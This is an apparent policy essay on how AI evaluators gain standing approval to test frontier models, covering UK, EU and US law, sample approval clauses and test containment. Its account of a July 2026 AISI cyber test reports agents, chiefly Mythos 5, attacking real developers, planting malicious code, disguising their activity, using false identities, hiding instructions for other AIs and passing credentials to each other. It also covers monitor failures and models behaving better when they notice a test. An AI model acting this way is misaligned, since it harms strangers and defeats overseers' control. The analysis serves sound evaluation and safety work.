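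Parliament also gets no vote on individual authorisations. An earlier version of the bill covered only tests of child abuse image generators and let regulations authorise the minister or "a person specified in the regulations", so outside testers would have been named in a document that Parliament could reject. The government replaced this with a wider power to authorise testers administratively. In its memorandum, the government argues that the people involved may change and that new authorisations must come quickly to avoid gaps in testing. It describes choosing a tester and setting conditions as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". It also says that leaving the detail to regulations lets the rules keep pace with the technology.

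The argument about speed is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why authorisations have no time limit, since a minister can renew an authorisation as quickly as grant one. Publishing a register of authorised testers wouldn't slow anything down either, and it would let Parliament and the public see who holds approvals.

The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners thought more still needed to be done. Section 111 permits testing but does not require it, so a developer that does not want to know the results can leave its model untested.

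Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they protect nobody until the regulations exist, and it is not clear whether ministers have made any. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the defence as "a delegated power" to permit relevant organisations to possess image generators for an appropriate purpose. Ministers had earlier named possible testers in the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, including AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet. They also planned a group of experts to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal material and support the researchers who would have to view it, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

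### Powers that need no consent

Having a defence to a crime doesn't entitle a tester to access a model. A charity with a minister's authorisation would still need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased system, and the AI Security Institute has no power to demand access to one.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the documents and information the office has requested are not enough. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A provider that refuses access faces a fine of up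 to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

Article 92 restricts the AI Office's power to compel testing. The office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model, and each request for access must give its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. These duties make Article 92 closer to case-by-case approval than to standing approval. When testing is compulsory, the developer needs the authority to justify each demand because it can't choose the evaluator or decline to renew. A developer that agrees to repeated tests can do both, so it can accept much looser terms.

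A company that knows the Commission could demand access has more reason to negotiate a standing approval with an evaluator it trusts, and the Commission has less reason to use its power if that evaluator's reports are thorough. However, Article 92 does not suspend national criminal law, so experts who tested for illegal images would still need a defence in the country where they worked.

UK law treats public bodies differently from outside testers. The Crime and Policing Act gives the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, a defence to the new image-generator offence. The defence covers acts done in the course of the agencies' functions or Ofcom's online safety functions, and it extends to anyone Ofcom employs or engages, or who assists it. None of them needs separate authorisation from a minister for that offence.

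### Whether evaluators should need a licence

An approval records that a particular grantor trusts a particular evaluator. Under a licensing system, a public authority would instead decide who is fit to evaluate AI systems before any developer chose among them. Experts appointed by the Commission under Article 92 already have to meet standards of expertise and independence from AI providers. In the United States, two proposals from 2026 differ over whether evaluators should have to meet similar requirements.

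Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, in the House on 23 July. It would require independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill also provides for standards and licensing for the evaluators. OpenAI has backed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

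Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, also requires independent evaluators but lets them certify themselves. They would register with the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and they would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

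*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects the objections. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a federal law that overrides state rules should at least be able to change over time.

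Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other issues, but that is not a defence of self-certification.

There are reasons to be cautious about licensing. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and a slow licensing office could keep new evaluators out for months. A government can also refuse a licence to an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. Mowshowitz meant this as a criticism, but a company might reasonably fear a regulator that favours some companies over others.

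Bullock's objection is still hard to answer when the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. The ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator next year. A light licence could address this without detailed rules on who is good at testing. It might require secure premises, disclosure of who pays the evaluator, and a public explanation whenever a developer changes evaluators.

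A licence could also shorten the negotiation of a standing approval, because the developer would not have to check every applicant's security and finances from scratch. But it would not settle whether a particular evaluator should run a particular cyber test on a new model every month. The confidentiality terms in an approval also could not override a legal duty, such as filing the 72-hour report.

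### Organisations and named people

A standing approval also has to name its holder. Section 111 refers to authorised "persons", a word that in UK legislation normally includes companies and other organisations. An organisation is a more practical holder than an individual for a year of testing, because it can continue the work when staff leave, fall ill or go on holiday. It can also buy insurance and pay for damage that would bankrupt a researcher.

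In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies let universities and nonprofits authorise their own researchers. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse the company traced to those keys. This would widen access and take decisions about individual researchers away from the company whose product they were testing. Meta already shared social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way. Longpre and colleagues also warned that a company might accept only a few partners and leave out the critical ones.

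If the approval names only an organisation, the developer may not know who is using a model with its safeguards off. A new employee could start work without the training the developer assumed everybody had. Where testers may see disturbing material, the employer also needs to know who has seen it in order to look after them. Approvals that name only individuals avoid these problems but create others. The work stops when one of them leaves, and the employer may treat a mistake as a private matter between the researcher and the developer.

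An approval can name both the organisation, as its holder, and the people who may act for it. The organisation must also take responsibility for software that acts on its behalf. An AI agent cannot sign an approval or pay compensation, and an evaluator that starts an agent should not be able to argue that nobody on the list took the harmful step.

None of the nonprofit's four tests is meant to produce the kinds of material that section 111 covers, so it doesn't need a minister's authorisation. It needs the developer's agreement, and its cloud company's if it rents machines for the cyber exercises. The first clause of its approval might read:

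1. The Developer gives this approval. Its chief security officer signs for it, and only that officer or a named deputy may agree to changes.
2. The Evaluator holds this approval and may not transfer it. Only the people listed in the schedule may run tests or see the raw results.
3. The Evaluator may add a person to the schedule by giving two working days' notice. The Developer may object within that time, in writing, on grounds of security or a conflict of interest.
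4. The Evaluator answers for everything that its staff, its contractors and the AI systems they operate do under this approval.
5. The Developer treats tests within this approval as authorised use of its systems. It waives any terms that would forbid them, will not suspend accounts or bring legal claims because of them, and will confirm that it authorised them if anybody else brings a claim.
6. This approval does not replace the consent of any other person or permit anything that the law forbids. It does not prevent the Evaluator from making a report that the law requires.

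The limited grounds for objection in the third paragraph stop the developer from removing a researcher for writing a critical report. The notice period has to be short because testing windows are short. The AI Security Institute had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. With five days' notice, a group on that schedule could not replace a chemist who fell ill on the first morning. Even two days' notice would use up most of the window, so the nonprofit should list a deputy for each specialist when it signs.

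## Setting limits on activities and places

The first clause of the nonprofit's approval specifies who may test, but not what they may do or where. Limits on activity must let the evaluator adapt its tests to each new model without permitting tests the developer would have refused if asked. A drafter can define permitted activity by its purpose, a list of methods, or the effects it may have.

### Purpose, methods and effects

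The Crime and Policing Act defines technology testing mostly by its purpose, so work counts if the tester is trying to find out certain things. Contracts for security testing usually list methods. The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith research combines purpose with effects, since it covers only work designed to avoid harm.

Any of these definitions can be too wide or too narrow. Suppose the nonprofit wants to make its simulated company network more realistic by adding an employee, played by a second AI model. The model under test can write to the employee and try to trick them into revealing a password. Many real break-ins start this way, so the result would be useful.

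An approval for "tests that measure the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks" covers the new exercise, but it also covers sending the same messages to a real company's staff, which would measure the same ability. With the wording "ability to exploit flaws in software", even the harmless version would need new permission, because tricking a person doesn't exploit a flaw in software. Purpose is also hard to check, since the developer can see the evaluator's actions in the logs but not the reasons for them.

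A list of permitted methods is easier to check. But if the list contains only scanning, password guessing and the use of known software flaws, the evaluator has to ask again before adding a simulated employee, even though the exercise involves no real person. If the developer adds "messages to users of the network", the list permits messages to anyone the model takes for a user, including people outside the simulation. Lists also go out of date as models find new methods.

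A limit on effects might forbid "any effect on a person or computer outside the test environment". This allows tests involving the simulated employee but not a real one, whatever the prompts. Read literally, it also forbids downloading a free tool from a public website, because the download uses somebody else's server. Yet it lets the model write a working attack on widely used software as long as the file stays inside the environment. The limit leaves a similar gap in the chemistry session, because a usable plan for making a poison is dangerous before anyone acts on it.

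A limit on effects is the best outer boundary for repeated tests because nobody has to rewrite it when the prompts change. The approval also needs a short list of permitted outside connections and rules for handling dangerous outputs. It should state the purpose too, or the evaluator could use the same access for paid security work that stays inside the environment.

### Rules of engagement

Professional security testers set out their limits in a document called the rules of engagement, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). The rules authorise the test team to carry out defined activities without asking for further permission, so they work as a standing approval for the length of one engagement. NIST's template covers the staff, the schedule, the test site, and the systems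 and techniques allowed. The two sides also agree in advance on what would make them halt the test.

Testers can face criminal charges when it is unclear which methods and places their approval covers. In September 2019, police in Iowa arrested two employees of the security company Coalfire who had entered the Dallas County courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire to test its security, but said it had not expected the testers to force their way into a building. The county, which owned the courthouse, had not agreed to any test. The two men faced burglary charges, which prosecutors later reduced and then dropped. Their actions arguably fitted the purpose of the contract, but the parties disagreed about which methods were permitted and whether the state could give permission for a county building.

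### Standing authorisation to scan government computers

A US government programme is closer to what the nonprofit needs. When the Heartbleed security flaw became public in April 2014, the Department of Homeland Security wanted to check other agencies' systems for it, but first had to get permission from individual agencies, which delayed the scans. That October, the Office of Management and Budget told civilian agencies to authorise regular scanning in advance.

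The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the same department, now does this work. Agencies keep an authorisation on file and give CISA a list of their internet addresses, which CISA scans repeatedly without asking again. A 2019 directive required agencies to report any change to the list within five working days. Without these reports, CISA could scan an address that now belonged to someone else.

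CISA uses the standing authorisation only for scans, which look for known weaknesses without exploiting them. It agrees separate rules of engagement for penetration tests, in which its staff try to break in. Based on the cost calculation, the same division seemed right for the nonprofit.

The comparison is limited because a scanner is predictable. It sends the same kinds of query to each address on the list and records any that fail. An AI agent that fails may instead try something its operator never considered.

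### Where an AI test takes place

The place of a courthouse break-in is obvious, but an AI test can happen in several places at once. The evaluator may sit in its own office while the model runs in the developer's data centre, the model's commands run on a rented machine, and the effects appear on a computer that belongs to someone else. These are the main choices:

| Place | Advantage | Drawback |
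|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | Evaluators can see unreleased models and internal records without taking copies away | The developer can watch the work and controls the conditions |
| Classified government facility | Testers can use secret information about weapons or cyber operations | Only cleared staff can take part, and they may be unable to publish the results |
| Secure remote connection | Evaluators use their own staff and tools while the model stays on the developer's computers | A thief with the right credentials could use the model, and the developer may see the test questions |
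| Test environment with internet access | The model has the tools and information that a real attacker would have | Its actions can reach strangers |
| Test environment without internet access | The model's actions stay inside if the barriers work | The evaluator has to supply every tool, and the model may notice that the setting is artificial |

Some of these options can be combined. For example, OpenAI's embedded evaluators work on the company's premises, but their tests could run in an isolated environment. Classified testing suits subjects where the questions are secret. In 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a top-secret environment. The nonprofit's chemistry questions might eventually need similar protection, but its staff would need security clearances first.

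"No internet access" also needs a definition. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the evaluator needs a connection to use it. The evaluator can keep the agent from accessing that connection by running control software on a separate machine, which passes the model's commands into the isolated environment and returns the results. An approval should describe this arrangement, because otherwise the evaluator would break the rule every time it used the model.

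### The incident of July 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests in July that caused trouble even though they stayed on the intended machines. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks, with a new one. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs across the two ranges and used virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems.

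The institute switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It also gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. This was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and the institute later admitted it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access.

The agents took their 19 out-of-scope actions between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of an open-source project, then tried and failed to plant malicious code in it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another false identity. It also tried to send harmful files to real people and to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems to follow. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same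 challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

A member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. Some of the activity had gone unnoticed since 25 July because the institute had not been monitoring the agents for out-of-scope actions in real time. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute later scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour.

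Some of the causes were the institute's own mistakes. In several runs, it had misconfigured the prompt so that the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. Near-impossible tasks may push models towards less legitimate methods. But this doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents also exceeded the scope in some runs with the right instructions. The institute had also never told the agents not to use the internet against real targets or deceive people. It had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

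Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models never did so in their 44 combined runs, but an average of fewer than nine runs each is too few to show that any of them is safe.

Even a fairly low rate of out-of-scope runs becomes a problem when an evaluator repeats the test. If each run had about a 3% chance of going out of scope, as GPT-5.6 Sol's figures suggest, the chance of at least one out-of-scope run in twelve would be 29%. At Mythos 5's rate of 21%, it would be 94%. These figures are for independent runs, but the runs in July weren't quite independent because some agents reused what others had left behind. The rates would also be different without internet access or with correct prompts.

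None of the agents broke out of its virtual machine. The tests would therefore have complied with an approval for tests "on the institute's research computers", even though they affected a public software platform and its users. A limit on place has to cover where a test can have effects as well as where its software runs.

### The models' part in it

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explained its actions. They took the agent's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue while a simulator answered its commands. Separately, they asked the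 model directly about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues say the evidence supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly concludes that its approach to the task is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence. For example, Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only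 whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between what models said and what they did in just three models.

Anthropic's own investigation found severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are improved training and awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that awareness accounts for part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. If they are right, a developer shouldn't relax the limits on a newer model just because it behaved well in a simulation.

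Outside experts also disagreed about what the main problem was. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned that talk of AI "going rogue" could obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that similar behaviour had appeared at several developers, all of which had strong financial reasons to prevent it. Both explanations can be true, and either way the evaluator should not rely on the model to respect the limits.

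### Why the environment has to enforce the limits

In ordinary security testing, the people who agree to the rules also carry out the test. In AI testing, the evaluator agrees to the rules but the model takes many of the actions, and the model can exceed the approval even when all the evaluator's staff comply with it. The evaluator therefore needs technical barriers as well as written limits. AISI (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

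Written instructions to the model are still useful. In the experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, the added section reduced attacks from 100% of samples to 12%. It might have worked better in the original instructions, where evaluators would normally state such limits. But a 12% failure rate is far too high when each failure is an attack on a stranger.

The instructions must also be true. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A model that relied on its instructions had some reason to treat everything it could reach as part of the exercise. One evaluation partner had built all the evaluations, so under a standing approval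 that partner could have repeated the error every month.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguished the summer's incidents by how the agents reached the internet. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs by accident, and the AI Security Institute connected its agents deliberately. A written ban on internet access would have prevented only the institute's incident. Preventing the others would have required working barriers and someone to check them. Martin saw the lack of monitoring as the common failure.

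Monitoring can fail too, particularly if it relies on the model's own account of its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's view that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in its own incident, because the model's faulty reasoning would have justified its actions. A network block applies regardless of the model's reasoning. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance of November 2026 for leaders who authorise cyber tests of AI, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends using credentials that expire quickly and rehearsing the emergency shutdown.

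### The institute's changes and their cost

On 1 October, the AI Security Institute announced the changes it had made while its riskiest testing was on hold. Agents in its cyber tests no longer have internet access, and two layers of blocking separate them from the outside world. If staff set up one layer wrongly, the other should still work. The institute also checks runs before they start and monitors them live. In August, it had promised to check that each task was correctly specified and that a model could solve it by the intended route.

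According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including how it assesses requests to enable internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. This is sensible, because a developer that switches off a model's safeguards for an evaluator has a direct interest in what the model can reach.

Smaller evaluators will find these changes hard to copy. Several of the institute's teams worked on them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and the first phase still took about two months. A nonprofit with a handful of staff might have to stop testing for much longer, or spend a large part of its budget on security engineers.

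The easiest precaution is probably to have no internet connection, since filtering a connection takes far more work than leaving it out. Live monitoring is harder because somebody has to respond to alerts whenever agents are running. A small evaluator could limit the staffing this requires by running its agents only during working hours.

A developer could also host the test environment, but it would then see the evaluator's tests and control the conditions. Small evaluators might do better to share an environment run by a larger evaluator. They could then split the cost, although a mistake in the environment would affect all of them.

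### Whether tight limits spoil the test

Tight limits can make a model look less dangerous than it is. The institute had therefore allowed internet access, since real attackers can look things up and download tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful test establishes a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that fails an offline test might still succeed with a search engine.

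AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that tests with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate what AI agents can do, especially newer ones. The finding concerns computing power, not network access, but removing useful tools could plausibly lead to the same error.

The evaluator can recover much of what an offline test loses by copying software, manuals and reference material into the environment beforehand and building imitations of the websites an attacker would use. Offline tests can still produce alarming results. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range the institute had built. If the institute kept to its October rule, the models did so without internet access.

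Supplying everything from inside creates its own risks. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's agents used an internal software package service as a message board, where they shared credentials and attack methods for weeks. After the company rebuilt the service and deleted the board, the agents found another way to communicate. An evaluator that provides a store of tools should make it read-only for agents and reset the environment after each run.

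The objection is harder to answer for tests of how a model chooses to behave. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. A model that notices a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so a more isolated environment could hide the conduct the evaluator is looking for. Evaluators can make simulations more convincing and study records of real use, but they can't give the model real people to attack, because those people haven't agreed to take part.

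The nonprofit mainly measures what models can do, so it loses less by working offline. If a test needs the internet, the developer can decide on it separately, with a list of the sites the agent may reach. The institute adopted a similar principle in August, when it said staff would have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

### The activity and place clause

Enforced limits could also change which tests belong under the standing approval. The earlier calculation favoured reviewing each exercise on the simulated company network separately, assuming that one exercise in a hundred was bad. It would not favour separate review if the rate were one in a thousand. Nobody has shown that barriers reduce the rate that much, so the developer might review the first few exercises separately and bring later ones under the standing approval once the barriers have passed their checks.

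The second clause might read:

1. The Evaluator may run the four tests in the schedule to measure what the Developer's models can do in cyberattacks and chemistry. It may change the prompts, questions and supporting software if the tests stay within this clause.
2. No test may affect a person, account, computer or network outside the test environment. Software or the Evaluator's listed staff must play every person whom a model can contact.
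3. Cyber exercises may run only in the test environment in the schedule, which has no internet access. Control software outside the model's reach handles the connection to the Developer's model service.
4. Two independent barriers must block every other outside connection. Before each monthly run, the Evaluator tests both barriers and checks that a model can complete each task by a permitted route. If any check fails, the run does not start.
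5. The Evaluator tells each model what it may and may not do. These instructions must describe the test environment truthfully.
6. The Evaluator resets the environment after every run and removes any accounts, files or messages that the model created.
7. Nobody may carry out a laboratory procedure that a model suggests. The Evaluator keeps hazardous chemistry answers and working attack software on encrypted computers at the premises in the schedule.
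8. The Developer must approve separately, in writing, any test that needs internet access or involves people other than the listed staff. It must also approve the first three exercises on the simulated company network.

Under this clause, the nonprofit can add its simulated employee without asking again once the first three network exercises are over. If it wants outside volunteers to play the employee, it needs the developer's approval, the volunteers' consent and possibly an ethics review. The truthfulness rule in the fifth paragraph limits what the nonprofit can test, because it can't tell a model that a simulated company is real in order to see how the model behaves. It can avoid saying whether the company is real, which is enough for tests that measure ability.

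## Which models an approval covers and how deep the access goes

The nonprofit's second clause permits tests of "the Developer's models" without defining the term. The developer will probably release several models during the year, and may not have started training the last of them when it signs. An AI developer can't list next autumn's models or say how capable they will be, whereas a company that hires security testers can usually list its computers in advance.

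### Versions, families and thresholds

Naming one version, such as Mythos 5, is the most cautious option because the developer has already assessed that model and knows what it is agreeing to. But the approval would not have covered Mythos 5.1, so the nonprofit would have kept testing an older model until someone amended the document.

Amendments need not cost much. Suppose the developer releases six models in a year and spends £2,000 reviewing each one. The annual cost of the standing approval would rise from the £39,200 calculated earlier to £51,200, still well below the £96,000 for 48 separate reviews. The delay matters more, because each review would fall in the last days before a release, when evaluators have the least time.

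Naming a family, such as "all Mythos models", avoids the amendments but makes the approval's coverage depend on how the developer names its models. A developer can release a much more capable model with only a small change in version number, or a modest one under a new brand. A family can also include large and small models with very different abilities.

An approval with a threshold covers every model above a certain level of computing power, capability or risk, whatever the model's name. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. A capability threshold is closer to the danger, but someone has to test the model before knowing whether the approval covers that testing.

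The developer's own risk rating is a practical substitute. OpenAI, for example, classifies its Astra model as having a "critical" level of cyber capability, according to Jones. The rating exists before release and requires no work from the evaluator, but using it lets the developer control what the approval covers.

An approval can use a threshold as a minimum or a maximum. A minimum saves the developer from handing over every trivial update, while a maximum requires a new decision for any model far more dangerous than the developer had in mind.

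Whichever method the parties choose, the approval should cover unreleased models as well as released ones. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that many governance proposals leave out companies' internal use of unreleased models. OpenAI's agents were working with an unreleased model when they began leaving each other notes in the company's software store.

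### Updates in the middle of a test

A model's name can stay the same while the product behind it changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested how well two versions of GPT-4 could tell whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version, partly because the later one was less responsive to prompts that asked it to reason step by step. An evaluator who recorded only "GPT-4" could have mistaken the drop for an error in the test.

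An AI system can change even when its model doesn't, because developers also adjust the hidden instructions, the filters that block dangerous requests, and the rules that send some questions to a different model. After Anthropic relaunched Claude Fable in summer 2026, new guardrails made it fall back on weaker models more often, according to the Cato Institute. A test of "Claude Fable" could therefore have measured another model some of the time.

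Suppose the nonprofit asks its chemistry questions on Monday, then repeats them on Thursday after giving the model a library of scientific papers. The score rises from 60% to 68%. If the developer loosened a filter on Wednesday, the nonprofit can't tell whether the library or the filter caused the improvement. It could repeat both halves of the test, but only if it knew about the change.

An approval should require each test run to use a fixed version of the model, with an identifier and a record of its settings. If the developer has to make an urgent security fix during a run, it should promptly tell the testers what changed and when. It doesn't have to explain how a filter works, since "we changed the chemistry filter at 2 p.m. on Wednesday" is enough for testers to tell which results are doubtful.

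The evaluator also needs access to old versions. Charnock and colleagues argue that continued access to a model after it has been replaced lets outsiders replicate results and makes it harder for developers to publish only their best runs. If next month's score jumps, the nonprofit can run the new test on the old model to see whether the model or the test is responsible. But the developer then has to keep an outdated model running and secure, possibly with its safeguards off.

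### The American testing agreements

CAISI, the US government's testing body, has agreements with AI companies that come close to a standing approval for future models. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to "major new models" before and after their release. Nobody had to name the models in advance, but the announcement didn't define "major". Since 2024, both companies have provided models for testing before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank.

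The government later renegotiated these partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. That is about two a month if they all followed the 2024 agreements.

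Several terms are public:

- CAISI can test models before and after release and carry out other research.
- Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.
- Evaluators from other parts of government may take part.

Because other agencies take part, it is hard to tell who holds the approval. A company that signs with CAISI may be admitting staff from agencies it has never dealt with. The agreements are also meant to help the government understand international competition in AI, a purpose that goes beyond safety.

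NIST says the drafters made the agreements flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI, which suggests new models don't need new agreements. But the announcement doesn't cover how long the agreements last, whether they renew automatically, or how either side can leave. It also doesn't cover which models a company must offer, how much notice the company gives, or whether it can withhold a model without explanation.

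Without those terms, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI has a standing right to test or an invitation that a company can withdraw at any time. Publishing a duration and a notice period would reveal nothing about a model, though there may be good reasons to keep technical annexes private. The renegotiation also shows that a change of government can alter the terms for everybody, including evaluators who had planned tests around the old ones.

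### The White House order

A month after the May agreements, President Trump signed an order that set up another route for testing, based on a threshold. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development, which avoids the problem of having to test a model to learn whether the rules apply.

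Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or clearance requirement for new models.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies worried a long window would delay products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries' testers.

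The threshold covers only cyber capability. A model with ordinary hacking skills and exceptional knowledge of poisons might never qualify, so the nonprofit could not simply copy the government's definition for its chemistry tests.

The government completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Reports suggest it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined either term. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Officials reportedly asked companies for versions as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

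Results from tests on a late version are more likely to apply to the product that customers receive. But once a model is ready to launch, its developer will be reluctant to wait much longer for test results. An evaluator can reduce the problem by doing most of its work on an early version and repeating a few quick tests on the final one.

The federal window could also leave other evaluators without time to test a model before release. If the nonprofit could start only after a 30-day government review, and then took the 20 business days that the EU's code suggests, the developer would have to delay releasing a finished model for about 58 days. Few companies would agree to that. The order doesn't make clear whether an independent evaluator counts as a "trusted partner", so the nonprofit can't tell whether the two periods could overlap.

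The process may also not be fully voluntary. Before the order, Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the president probably lacked the legal power to force companies into a review. They considered emergency and defence-production laws and proposed two or three weeks of voluntary testing by CAISI instead. In June, however, the government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down. The institute calls the result "a licensing system in disguise".

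OpenAI restricted a new model that same month at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cyber model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). But *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. That may be correct as a matter of law, but a company that has seen a competitor's models shut down will find it hard to refuse a request.

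### How much of a testing process can stay secret

The government has reasonable grounds to keep the tests themselves secret. If it published its cyber questions, they could end up in training data and inflate later scores. Publishing detailed methods could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

Londoño, a critic of the framework, agrees in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) that evaluations should not reveal information useful for cyberattacks, but he sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. He argues that the public can't tell whether a model passed on its merits or because its developer had political connections if these are hidden.

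Secrecy also affects companies unequally. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company that attended the White House briefing can prepare its next model for review, while a smaller competitor may not know whether it can submit one.

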